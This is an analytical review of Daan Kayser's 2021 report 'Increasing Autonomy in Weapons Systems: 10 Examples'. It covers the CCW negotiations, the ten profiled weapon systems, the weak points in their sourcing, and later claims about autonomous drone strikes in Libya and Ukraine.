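# "Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems: 10 Examples", the 2021 report by Automated Decision Research

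## What is the report, and why did it appear in December 2021?

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems: 10 examples that can inform thinking* is a paper that Daan Kayser wrote in December 2021 about weapons that automate part of the work of finding and attacking a target. Kayser profiles nine weapon systems and one targeting computer, from Australia, China, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. The paper is labelled a "preliminary research report" on its cover and is seventeen pages long, excluding endnotes.

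Kayser wrote the report for Automated Decision Research, together with PAX, a Dutch peace organisation. Automated Decision Research is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The coalition formed in October 2012, according to its *About Us* page, and PAX sits on its steering committee. The research arm was new when the report came out, as Stop Killer Robots says it was created in 2021 and launched in 2022.

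Kayser is more reserved than the publisher. He describes trends that "could be useful to identify areas where regulation may be necessary", but he proposes no treaty text and does not say which of the ten systems should be illegal.

### The Geneva conference

PAX's page for *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) is dated 15 December 2021, halfway through the Sixth Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which ran in Geneva from 13 to 17 December. Kayser mentions only "international legal discussions" and does not tie the paper to the conference, but it seems unlikely that a campaign for a treaty picked that week by accident.

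The CCW restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. They had discussed autonomous weapons since 2013, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member state may join. The group's mandate ran out in 2021, the year of the convention's five-yearly review conference, so states had to decide what should follow. In a briefing paper written before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2021) presented the choice as one between negotiating a new protocol to the convention and negotiating outside the convention. States could also continue discussions without opening negotiations.

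Delegates also disagreed about whether international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already deals with these weapons well enough. Laura Bruun describes the disagreement in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, written for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law calls for value judgements that people cannot hand over to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States answered that the law does not explicitly require human involvement, and that giving some tasks to machines might improve compliance. Delegates could not agree on how to define the weapons either. France and Germany had inspired a proposal to separate "fully" from "partially" autonomous weapons, but several delegations doubted that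 this distinction could serve as a basis for regulation.

The chair of the expert group, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, suggested a political declaration and a mandate to work towards an "instrument" on the subject. The United States worried that the word "instrument" prejudged the outcome in favour of a treaty. Russia wanted only to renew the old mandate. When the experts' last session closed on 8 December, they had agreed on a few paragraphs and made no recommendation about a future mandate.

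At the review conference, states accepted a compromise. The United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) reproduces their decision that the experts would meet for ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty days, and many had wanted a mandate to negotiate, which they did not get. In a statement on 20 December, Human Rights Watch (2021) counted 40 countries in favour of new law and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for stopping them. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign and was not a neutral observer. But Bruun also reports that many delegations saw Russia as a significant obstacle in the expert group, and that sixteen states, including Germany and the Netherlands, complained jointly about how others had used the veto.

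### From a radar signal to a strike

A simple weapon can illustrate most of the vocabulary in this dispute. Soldiers launch a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead towards an area where they expect an enemy air-defence radar. The aircraft flies there and circles. This is navigation, which an autopilot can do without any information about targets. Meanwhile, a receiver picks up radio emissions, and software compares them with stored patterns. When a signal matches, the weapon has detected a possible target. The matched pattern is called a target profile. The software that does the matching is called automatic target recognition, whether it works on radar signals or on the shape of a tank in a camera image.

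A loitering munition is a weapon that waits over an area for a target. Suppose one detects signals from two radars. A person or a machine must pick one, which is called selection. A person may then look at a video feed and permit the attack on that radar, which is called human approval. Finally, in the strike, the aircraft dives into the radar and destroys itself. The Israeli Mini Harpy, one of Kayser's ten examples, hunts radars in roughly this way.

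Machines can take over any of these steps while people keep the others, so Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for SIPRI, examine autonomy function by function rather than as a property of the whole weapon. They point out that autonomy troubles few people when it is used for navigation but many more when it is used for targeting. A munition that flies itself to the area and then waits for a person's permission to strike is very different from one that strikes unaided once it finds a match, though a manufacturer may call both autonomous in a brochure.

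Without that approval, the soldiers still choose the area, the moment of launch and the kind of signal to look for, but they do not know which radar the aircraft will hit, or exactly where and when. This situation fits Kayser's definition of autonomous weapons, which "detect targets and apply force to them based on sensor inputs". He contrasts them with weapons for which a human operator sets the specific place and time of the strike.

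The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Kayser acknowledges that landmines meet it, and Boulanin and Verbruggen can reduce a mine's operation to one rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it falls between two values. The US definition required only that a weapon, once activated, be able to select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it covers a radar hunter that attacks without approval. A British definition of 2017 required a system able to understand "a higher-level of intent and direction". The radar hunter does not meet that standard, and it is hard to think of anything on sale in 2021 that did. A government could therefore renounce autonomous weapons in the British sense and still use radar hunters.

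Kayser gives no source for his wording, but it closely matches what others in the campaign were writing at the time. In its briefing before the conference, Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty to cover every weapon that selects and engages targets based on sensor inputs, meaning weapons in which sensor processing, rather than a person, determines the target.

Mines and radar-hunting weapons were not new in 2021, but Kayser writes that earlier weapons of this sort were mostly defensive. They often stayed in one place, close to their operators, and had fixed profiles that limited what they could attack. Newer ones can cover more ground for longer, and their profiles may be more complex or open to change. With each of these changes, the person who launches the weapon knows less about what it will strike. Kayser expects further steps of this kind rather than a "watershed moment", which makes the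 process awkward to regulate because no single product marks the point at which people have lost control.

How much control people should keep is disputed. Campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" to mean that a person has enough understanding, judgement and power to intervene that they can be said to govern the use of force. Bruun reports that most delegations in the expert group preferred the term "human control", but that opposition from countries including Canada, Israel and the United States kept it out of the agreed language.

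### What ten examples can show

Kayser took his information from company websites and from what he calls trusted, military-oriented media. He warns that much technical and operational detail is not public, and he asks readers to send corrections. The evidence is thinner than the long list of endnotes might suggest. For instance, he cites the manufacturer's own pages and a *Jane's Defence Weekly* report on the Mini Harpy's announcement to explain how the weapon finds and strikes a target. These sources are good evidence that Israel Aerospace Industries advertises the capability, but they don't establish whether it works as advertised or how an army would set it up in the field.

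Manufacturers also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the autonomy of their systems, as Kayser notes. Some firms use "autonomy" as a selling point because it sounds innovative, while others stress that a human decides, perhaps with the public debate in mind. A reader therefore cannot correct for marketing by discounting every claim, since some may understate a system's autonomy.

"Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems: 10 Examples" covers systems chosen for their diversity of capability, scale, operating environment and country of origin. Four are loitering munitions, two are boats, two are ground vehicles and one is a helicopter. The tenth, the Agile Condor, is a computer pod for a drone. One good example is enough to establish that a capability exists, or at least that someone claims to have it, so the ten support the modest conclusion that by 2021 companies on several continents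 were building or advertising autonomous functions for use at sea, on land and in the air.

The ten examples were picked for variety, so they do not show how common the capability is. If a person approves the strike in most of them, the same may not be true of most weapons on the market. The countries chosen are not representative of the industry either, since Kayser names Western Europe and South Korea among the early leaders in the field but includes neither in his ten.

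The word "increasing" in the title requires still more evidence, because showing a trend takes measurements from at least two dates, and the profiles describe the systems as they stood around 2021. Kayser relies largely on general statements with few notes to support the growth in producers, operating time and types of target. He adds some figures on patents and money. For example, the US Army's robotics budget rose from 20 million dollars in 2014 to 379 million in 2021, but an army can spend a robotics budget on machines that never select a target. Autonomy may well be increasing, but the ten profiles and this budget figure do not measure the trend.

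SIPRI had taken a more systematic approach four years earlier. Boulanin and Verbruggen recorded the type, purpose, users, state of development and autonomous capabilities of 381 military systems, armed and unarmed, from twelve countries. Their dataset, which they dated to April 2017, let them compare whole classes of weapon and draw general conclusions that Kayser's ten examples could not have supported. They concluded that the existing weapons able to acquire and engage targets on their own were mostly defensive systems under human supervision. Loitering weapons were the only offensive type they knew to have this ability.

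Boulanin and Verbruggen called their survey non-comprehensive, and its twelve countries included neither Turkey nor Australia, both of which Kayser covers. It describes the situation in 2017 and is now dated. They also recommended that diplomats use case studies to reconnect the argument about law, ethics and human control with the weapons that people actually build and use. Kayser's paper does something close to that, whether or not he had the recommendation in mind, and it is fairer to judge it as a set of cases than as a small survey.

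He does not argue that all ten count as autonomous weapons. He writes that most of them allow for a human decision at the point where force is applied, although many could be configured to work without one. He also does not present the ten as worse than others he might have picked. Where PAX's publicity differs from the paper, it is bolder and less reliable. PAX's page describes "a new generation of weapon systems being deployed", but two of the ten, Russia's Marker and the American Robotic Combat Vehicle, were still experimental vehicles or prototypes.

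### The weapons monitor

Kayser closed by promising that the project would keep building its picture of autonomy in weapons during 2022. A weapons monitor, a running list of systems with features of interest, followed in 2023. It held 25 systems by the end of that year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* (2023), which repeats, in nearly the same words, Kayser's caveat that not all the systems listed are autonomous weapons. The campaign said it would keep adding entries. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* gives no newer total, so 25 may not be the current total.

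The project came to study governments at least as much as weapons. By the time of Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the project's separate monitor of state positions covered 186 states, 117 of which favoured negotiating a binding treaty. When the UN secretary-general collected states' views on autonomous weapons in 2024, the project reviewed the 58 government submissions, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) drew on that review.

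The work remains small. For the last five months of 2025, after the campaign began operating as an independent Swiss association, its accounts show about 53,000 Swiss francs for "Research & Monitoring". That year the campaign also widened its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, which help people choose targets but do not necessarily attack them. The closest of Kayser's ten examples is the Agile Condor, a computer that nominates targets and the only entry he says is not a weapon.

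## What do the ten profiles say the machine does, and what is left to people?

Kayser gives each of the ten systems one page, with a short overview and a list of specifications. The "Autonomy" entry in each list covers navigation, target recognition and the use of weapons together, so people may have very different tasks in two systems with similar entries. The table below separates what the machine does from what people do. It follows Kayser's December 2021 text, much of which repeats manufacturers' claims.

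| System | Type | Status in 2021 | What it does by itself | What a person does | Endurance or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 40 (Australia) | Loitering munition | Sold to the Australian and British militaries | Flies, identifies and tracks targets | Confirms the attack; can disarm the munition in flight | 30–60 min, or about 12 min with a 110 g payload; 20 km |
| JARI (China) | Armed boat | Launched in 2019, then on sea trials | Navigates; reportedly undertakes "combat activities" after receiving commands | Gives commands or steers remotely | 926 km |
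| Blowfish (China) | Uncrewed helicopter | On sale; reported Chinese military order in 2020 | Flies, recognises and tracks targets, attacks after approval | Approves the attack | 60 min; 25 km |
| Seagull (Israel) | Boat for hunting mines and submarines | In use with the Israeli Navy, including in NATO exercises | Navigates | Controls the weapons remotely | More than 4 days; 100 km from the operator |
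| Mini Harpy (Israel) | Loitering munition | On the market since 2019 | Loiters, detects radar emissions and locks on; has a "fully autonomous" option | Watches a video feed, approves the strike and can stop it; role in the autonomous option unclear | 120 min; 100 km |
| Marker (Russia) | Ground vehicle | Experimental | Navigates and detects targets | Approves the attack | No figure |
| KUB (Russia) | Loitering munition | Shown in 2019; naval version tested in 2021 | Loiters, recognises objects and dives on the target | Enters coordinates or loads an image of the target type; no approval step named | 30 min |
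| Kargu (Turkey) | Loitering munition | In Turkish service since 2020 | Flies, recognises and tracks targets | Approves or aborts the attack | 30 min; 15 km |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle (US) | Family of ground vehicles | Prototypes | Follows a programmed route; software helps to recognise targets | Controls the weapons remotely | No figure |
| Agile Condor (US) | Computer pod for the MQ-9 Reaper drone | Tested on a Reaper in 2020 | Identifies, classifies and nominates targets | Decides how to respond | Depends on the aircraft |

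### Who aims and who approves

Of the nine weapons, the Seagull leaves the most to people. The boat can steer itself, but an operator on land or on a mother ship controls its machine gun. It can stay at sea for more than four days, the longest endurance in the table, so a long mission does not in itself mean people have handed over the decision to attack.

The Robotic Combat Vehicle also had remote-controlled weapons in 2021. Each vehicle needed two operators, one to drive and one to control the weapons. The US Army planned to add software that would recognise enemy vehicles and make recommendations to the commander. One operator could then run several vehicles and would only have to give permission to attack, rather than aim the weapons. Roque (2021) reported in May that the Army wanted 84.5 million dollars for the following year to continue developing the vehicles and prepare an experiment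 with soldiers.

The Blowfish already works somewhat like this, if its Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, is right. Ziyan advertises software that can recognise vehicles, drones and people, and Kayser writes that the helicopter attacks automatically after an operator approves. His source is *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that passes on a company statement. According to Ziyan, up to ten helicopters can take off at the push of a button, fly to a "designated target" and attack together once they receive the order. It is not clear whether the person giving the order picks out a particular vehicle or only a group of them.

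Soldiers fire the Drone 40 from a grenade launcher, and it then flies on four rotors. In *A drone with a can-doom attitude*, an article on the defence technology news site C4ISRNET, the manufacturer's chief executive, Travis Reddy, says the drone can distinguish the radar profile of a T-72 tank and follow it autonomously. He promises that the drone will never attack without a person's confirmation. But he also wants it to be "almost fire and forget", with a reminder when it arrives or needs a decision, so that the operator can keep fighting in the meantime. A soldier who breaks off from a firefight to confirm a strike may not have much time to check the target.

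Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) offers the Mini Harpy with two operating modes. In one, an operator with a video feed approves the strike. The other is "fully autonomous", which Kayser thinks most likely means that the weapon detects and attacks a target without approval. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, quote a more precise account from the aviation press, in which the weapon can attack by itself when it homes in on radio emissions, but a person guides it by camera against targets that emit nothing. The weapon might therefore need a person to attack a truck but not to attack a radar.

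Even the supervised mode is a little unclear. When IAI announced the Mini Harpy in 2019, it described a weapon that locks on to a threat and attacks, with an operator who can call off the attack at any stage. This gives the operator less control than having to approve the strike, because the weapon may carry on if the operator hesitates or the radio link fails, while one that needed approval would not attack.

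Kayser mentions no approval step for the KUB, though this may be a gap in the public information rather than in how the weapon works. The operator can choose the target by entering its coordinates, or reportedly load an image of the type of target to look for. Kayser adds that the KUB can acquire coordinates through "automatic target recognition". This is firmer than the manufacturer's own wording, which CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine, but That Could Change* quotes and calls vague. Kayser also does not specify whether the JARI's commands are narrow, such as sinking a particular ship, or broad, such as patrolling a strait. These would leave very different decisions to the boat.

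The Agile Condor searches the Reaper's camera and radar data for objects of interest and passes the results on. It does this on board, so the drone can transmit selected data instead of everything it records. This saves bandwidth, but people on the ground may see only what the software has picked out. A target the system identifies need not lead to an attack. In a developer's video that Kayser describes, the system recognises a person's face and alerts an operator, who sends a convoy by another route.

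### Four increases in capability

Kayser finds that recent weapons can operate for longer and over larger areas, be programmed with more types of target, work together in larger numbers, and do more tasks without people.

Time in the air matters most when a person's last decision comes at launch. A Mini Harpy flying at its loitering speed of 55 to 85 knots (about 102 to 157 km/h) covers at most about 204 to 315 km in 120 minutes. A KUB flying at 80 to 130 km/h covers 40 to 65 km in 30 minutes. These distances measure the flight path, not the area searched, because a loitering weapon may circle over the same ground. They include the trip out. If the search area is 100 km away, a Mini Harpy at 85 knots needs 38 minutes to get there and has 82 minutes left.

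Suppose soldiers check an area, find one enemy radar, and launch either weapon. A truck driving at 40 km/h can travel 20 km during the KUB's half-hour flight, but 80 km during the Mini Harpy's two-hour flight. By then, the radar may have left or switched off, another may have started transmitting, and civilians may have stopped nearby. When the soldiers approve the launch, they therefore know much less about which object the Mini Harpy will hit and who will be near it than they would with the KUB. This difference mostly disappears if an operator looks at a video feed and approves the strike just before it happens.

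The manufacturer markets the weapon partly for its usefulness under this uncertainty. In the 2019 announcement, IAI executive Boaz Levy recommends the Mini Harpy for targets that "blink" for a few seconds, because it does not rely on a precise reference point and can wait for the target to appear. A weapon like this is most useful when nobody knows the target's exact location at launch.

The two-hour endurance figure comes from that announcement. IAI's later figures are lower, at least 80 minutes on its product page and one hour in its brochure *Mini HARPY* (2025). An endurance of one hour would halve the distances above.

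The Mini Harpy is also poor evidence that endurance has grown. Watts and Bode list nine hours and a range of 200 km for the original Harpy, whose development began in the 1980s. But the original weighs 114 kg, while the Mini Harpy weighs about 45 kg and a Drone 40 weighs less than a bag of sugar. The profiles suggest that smaller weapons can now loiter, so an infantry unit can have one. Kayser's point about lighter parts and better batteries fits this trend well, though it is a different trend from longer flights.

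The profiles better support the claim about targets. The original Harpy searches for radio emissions. The Mini Harpy adds cameras, the Drone 40 can reportedly recognise a tank, and the Blowfish can reportedly recognise people. The Kargu's manufacturer was reportedly working on facial recognition. Kayser notes that autonomous targeting began mostly at sea and in the air, where there are fewer objects to confuse with a target, and that many loitering munitions require human approval because the ground is full of civilians and civilian objects. A wider range of targets therefore need not mean less human control. If the press account is right, the Mini Harpy's cameras let it attack new kinds of target and also involve an operator.

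Seven of the ten profiles mention swarms or groups, but for the JARI, the KUB and the Robotic Combat Vehicle these were only intentions. The firmest number comes from STM, which says one ground station can control up to 30 of its Kargu drones. Each can fly for about 30 minutes, so one person who had to approve all 30 strikes in a single flight would have an average of one minute for each. Russia reportedly tested five Markers that shared out targets and took up firing positions without human involvement. For this, Kayser relies on a Russian news agency whose headline attributes the story to "a source", and the passage he quotes does not mention any firing. He acknowledges that most swarms were still remote controlled or preprogrammed.

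Navigation is the clearest example of a task done without people, though Kayser is not quite consistent about it. He writes in his introduction that ground vehicles still need a person to steer them remotely, but then describes the Marker as navigating autonomously and patrolling a spaceport by itself. Perhaps he considers a guarded perimeter much easier than a battlefield. Much of his evidence on targeting concerns what developers want to do next. The US Army hoped to reduce the operator's role to giving permission, and the Marker's developer expected "a gradual reduction in the role of the operator".

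### Producers, prices and budgets

Kayser also argues that more countries are making such weapons, with China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe joining the earlier leaders. Five of his ten examples come from the first three, but he chose the ten partly for their variety of origin. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) offers better evidence, at least for loitering munitions. It cites research that found manufacturers in up to 24 states, and its own sample includes products from Poland and Taiwan.

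Cheaper parts help explain the spread. Reddy told C4ISRNET that a Drone 40 cost less than $1,000 and that he hoped to reach about $500. He estimated that designing a radar for it from scratch would have pushed the price to between $10,000 and $15,000, so the company used chips from the car industry that cost tens of dollars. At such prices, an army can afford to lose the weapon in every attack. Manufacturers in countries without a large defence industry can buy the same chips, although Reddy does not make that point.

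The patent figures are harder to connect with the ten systems. Kayser reports that the United States received 26% of military robotics patents between 2005 and 2015, China 25% and Russia 17%, and that China has received the most each year since 2016. The top three countries for military AI patents were the United States, South Korea and China. Computer vision accounted for 29% of those patents between 2005 and 2019, and machine learning for 28%. A weapon needs computer vision or something similar to recognise a tank in a camera image, but computer vision has many other military uses. Israel and Turkey do not appear in these rankings, yet they built three of Kayser's ten examples.

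The US Army's robotics budget had reached 171 million dollars by 2018. Kayser gives a figure of 379 million for 2021, which ExecutiveGov (2021) says is the amount the Army requested, compared with a budget of 17 million in fiscal 2015. The Army listed aims such as reducing soldiers' workload and improving supply, and weapons were one of several payloads it wanted to buy.

### Which systems could work without approval?

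Kayser's main inference is that most of the systems keep a human decision before an attack, but that many "could be configured" to work without one.

In seven of the ten profiles, a person approves the attack or controls the weapons, at least in the usual mode. The exceptions are the JARI and the KUB, where the person's role is unclear, and the Agile Condor, which does not apply force. In their larger sample, Bode and Watts also found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring a person to authorise the strike. They worry, though, that this control may be "more nominal than meaningful".

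Support for the second part is strongest for the Mini Harpy, because IAI openly advertises both modes. The evidence is less direct for the Blowfish, the Drone 40, the Kargu and the Marker. Each can reportedly find or recognise a target and move by itself, so a person's approval may be the main step between detection and attack. An engineer could plausibly remove that step by changing only the software, but the profiles don't report that any of the four manufacturers advertises such a setting, and STM has denied that the Kargu can attack autonomously. The KUB and the JARI may need no change, or may depend on a person more than the published descriptions suggest.

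Even if the approval step can be removed, a system may not work well without it. Software that suggests targets can be useful even if it is often wrong, as long as someone rejects the mistakes, but it could be useless or disastrous if it attacked everything it suggested. Kayser gives no error rates for any of the ten systems. Watts and Bode add that they cannot tell from public sources whether armies have used such latent capabilities to attack without approval.

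The Seagull and the Robotic Combat Vehicle give the inference little support, because people still operated their weapons, and an autonomous version of either would need new targeting functions as well as a new setting. The Agile Condor could supply some of those functions to a Reaper, but someone would have to connect its target nominations to the drone's missiles. Kayser raises this possibility but acknowledges that the material he consulted does not explicitly mention it.

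## Have the report's claims held up since 2021?

Kayser's profiles of the Kargu and the KUB, the Turkish and Russian loitering munitions, need the most correction of the ten. In each, he repeats a claim about what the weapon can do without a person, and the evidence for that claim is weaker than he suggests.

### The Kargu in Libya

Kayser cites a UN report for the claim that the Kargu attacked in Libya without needing a data link to its operator. His source is the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), with which the panel sent its final report to the Security Council.

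The panel was describing an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, in which forces of the Government of National Accord, an ally of Turkey, drove back the troops of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The International Committee of the Red Cross reproduces the passage in its online casebook, under the title *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without a data link to their operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Kayser quotes the sentence about programming but leaves out the words "lethal autonomous", perhaps because he did not want to classify the weapon himself.

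The panel claimed less than the later headlines did. Its use of "or" leaves it unclear which kind of machine made any given attack, and "remotely engaged" would normally mean that someone was at the controls. The sentence about programming describes how the weapons were set up, not a particular strike. Kayser lists flying to fixed coordinates among the Kargu's functions, and that needs no data link either. Only the word "find" suggests that the drone searched for a target. The panel also did not specify whether the attacks killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted.

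The sourcing is thin too. Steve Trimble's Aviation Week article, *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, reports that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. The source's identity matters because someone who had prepared the drones for launch could know whether they would search for targets by themselves, but a soldier under attack could not. As UNIDIR, the UN's research institute for disarmament, puts it in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one."

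STM denied that its drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the allegation. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he insists that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engage a target they have not fully identified, but he concedes that "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." His assurance concerns the Turkish armed forces, whereas the panel was writing about drones used by Libyan forces. Both STM and Demir's agency had reasons to object, since STM wanted to sell the drone and its presence in Libya broke a UN arms embargo. The text of Kayser's profile mentions neither the single source nor STM's denial about Libya, though it does cite the company's view that a human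 should ethically be "in the loop".

According to UNIDIR, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover the Kargu if it could carry out every step of an attack and tell targets apart by details such as faces. If it only locked on to an object in its video and followed it, it was closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR suspects that the drone was somewhere between the two, able to pick out moving objects and perhaps people but unable to set priorities or apply the laws of war. It adds that programming the drone for its mission was itself a form of human control.

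Kayser's definition is less demanding, since it requires no tactical or legal reasoning. It depends mainly on whether a person or the software picked what the drone hit, and the public evidence doesn't establish that either. The Libyan case supports his statement that an autonomous attack by the Kargu is technically possible, but it is poor evidence that one took place.

### The KUB's "visual identification"

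Kayser writes that the KUB reportedly has AI visual identification, which can recognise and classify objects in real time. The claim drew wide attention in March 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when WIRED ran a story about the drone. Gregory Allen, who directed an AI governance project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, re-examined the claim in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine*. He found that the evidence for it consisted mainly of two press releases from Kalashnikov, the parent company of the KUB's maker, ZALA Aero.

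One release announces "Artificial Intelligence Visual Identification", evidently the feature Kayser describes. Allen points out that this release never mentions the KUB or any military use. It advertises drones to industrial and agricultural customers. ZALA also could not simply move the software into a weapon, because recognition software learns from labelled images that closely resemble what it will see in use. A company can get such images far more easily from its customers than from an enemy army.

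The other release, from 2019, does concern the KUB. It says that the operator enters the target's coordinates or they come from a "payload targeting image". Allen thinks this describes an ordinary loitering munition, in which a person watches the drone's video and selects a target, and the drone then stays locked on and flies to it. An executive at Rostec, the Russian state company that partly owns Kalashnikov, compared the KUB to the Israeli Orbiter 1K, whose operators choose targets in this way. Allen also thought it odd that Kalashnikov would have kept quiet about such a feature if it existed, since the company talked freely about its ambitions for combat AI and boasted of the KUB's use in Ukraine.

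None of this proves that the KUB lacked recognition software, and Allen acknowledges that ZALA might have upgraded it. He does not discuss Kayser's separate statement that an operator can load an image of the intended type of target. If Kayser is right, the KUB might search for any object of that type instead of following one that a person had marked. But a press release about civilian drones does not support a claim about a munition. Automated Decision Research repeated the claim in a later paper on digital dehumanisation, the reduction of people to data.

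### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The US Army cancelled the Robotic Combat Vehicle in 2025 and followed it with a cheaper programme. Kayser had counted the Army's plans for the vehicle as evidence of growing autonomy in targeting, but the original programme ended before it could fulfil them. The cancellation does not show that the targeting software had failed or that the Army had lost interest in having one operator supervise several vehicles.

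### Jamming and the operator's link in Ukraine

Kayser's forecast of "continued steps towards more autonomy", without a watershed moment, did not depend on any one product. Largely because of jamming, the war in Ukraine has tested that forecast on a scale nobody could have foreseen in December 2021.

A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by watching its video and sending commands over a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the drone may be lost just before it arrives. Engineers have responded with software that stores an image of the target. Once the pilot finds and marks a vehicle, the software locks on, and the drone completes its dive even if the signal disappears. The pilot chooses the vehicle, and the software does the last part of the flying and aiming.

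Allen predicted in 2022 that a long war would bring more jamming, which would make Russia want more autonomous drones. Kayser does not list jamming among the causes of growing autonomy.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) shows why commanders wanted the software. Autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS states that one or two drones could now do the work of eight or nine, which roughly matches those rates if each attempt is independent. Training could take as little as half an hour. CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who had products to sell, so the figures may be flattering.

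Even so, CSIS concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield and that people still decided whether to engage. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground vehicles and drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

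*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), published that June by the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, reached the similar conclusion that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Its evidence on how well the drones worked is less encouraging than CSIS's. One Ukrainian manufacturer called its machine-vision technology "raw" after almost two years of testing. The technology had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS gave an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Different cameras and aircraft may explain the gap, but performance evidently varied widely. In one video from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

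Both armies also countered jamming in a simpler way, by fitting drones with fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's video and commands without a radio signal. According to Stepanenko, Russian developers pursued these drones alongside machine vision so that they would not have to wait for the software to mature. Jamming therefore encouraged autonomy but also led to a weapon that a person controls throughout.

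But Stepanenko also reports that in May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist described a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six, with wings in different colours so that the drones could recognise one another. It navigated by comparing the terrain below with stored images. It reportedly detected, classified and selected targets, and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day in test configurations. If the description was accurate, Russia was already testing drones that selected targets without human approval, although both research groups were right that such weapons were far from routine.

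### The test near Chasiv Yar

Two reports in 2026 contained claims that such weapons had killed people. The earlier claim comes from a New Scientist article by Matthew Sparkes, published on 10 June. The article appears in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) because one of the institute's professors comments on the case. The article's main source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company.

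By his account, the test took place in 2024, near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front in what he called "Terminator mode", instructed to destroy everything they found in a set area. The test killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The operators had no radio link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

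If this is true, the drones were clearly autonomous weapons in Kayser's sense, because people chose the area and the moment of launch but the drones selected the targets. It would also show that an army can remove human approval without very good recognition software, because a drone programmed to attack everything doesn't have to distinguish a soldier from a civilian, or a working tank from a wreck.

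All the evidence comes from Kokhanovskyy. *Line Crossed?* says he "confirmed" the killings, but there was no earlier official account for him to confirm. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) is more careful, noting that the claim originates with Kokhanovskyy and that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy has a stake in the subject, since he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. Because there was no video, the company could have learned what the drones hit only afterwards, and nobody can now reconstruct what each drone detected before it struck. Mako warns that this is a general problem because weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or footage for an investigator to check.

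His company has not repeated the test. One academic inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The ban could equally explain why nobody tried again. Officials who appeared with Kokhanovskyy at a press conference said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

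### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

Investigators had more evidence in the other case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) summarises an investigation that The New York Times published on 24 August.

Ukrainian experts examined wreckage of this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya. They found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and said that none of the roughly six drones in the group had been transmitting. Each of the two wrecks that reporters saw contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators could read the data on one such computer because it was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain for navigation and, they said, code showing which categories of object the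 drone had been trained to recognise and attack.
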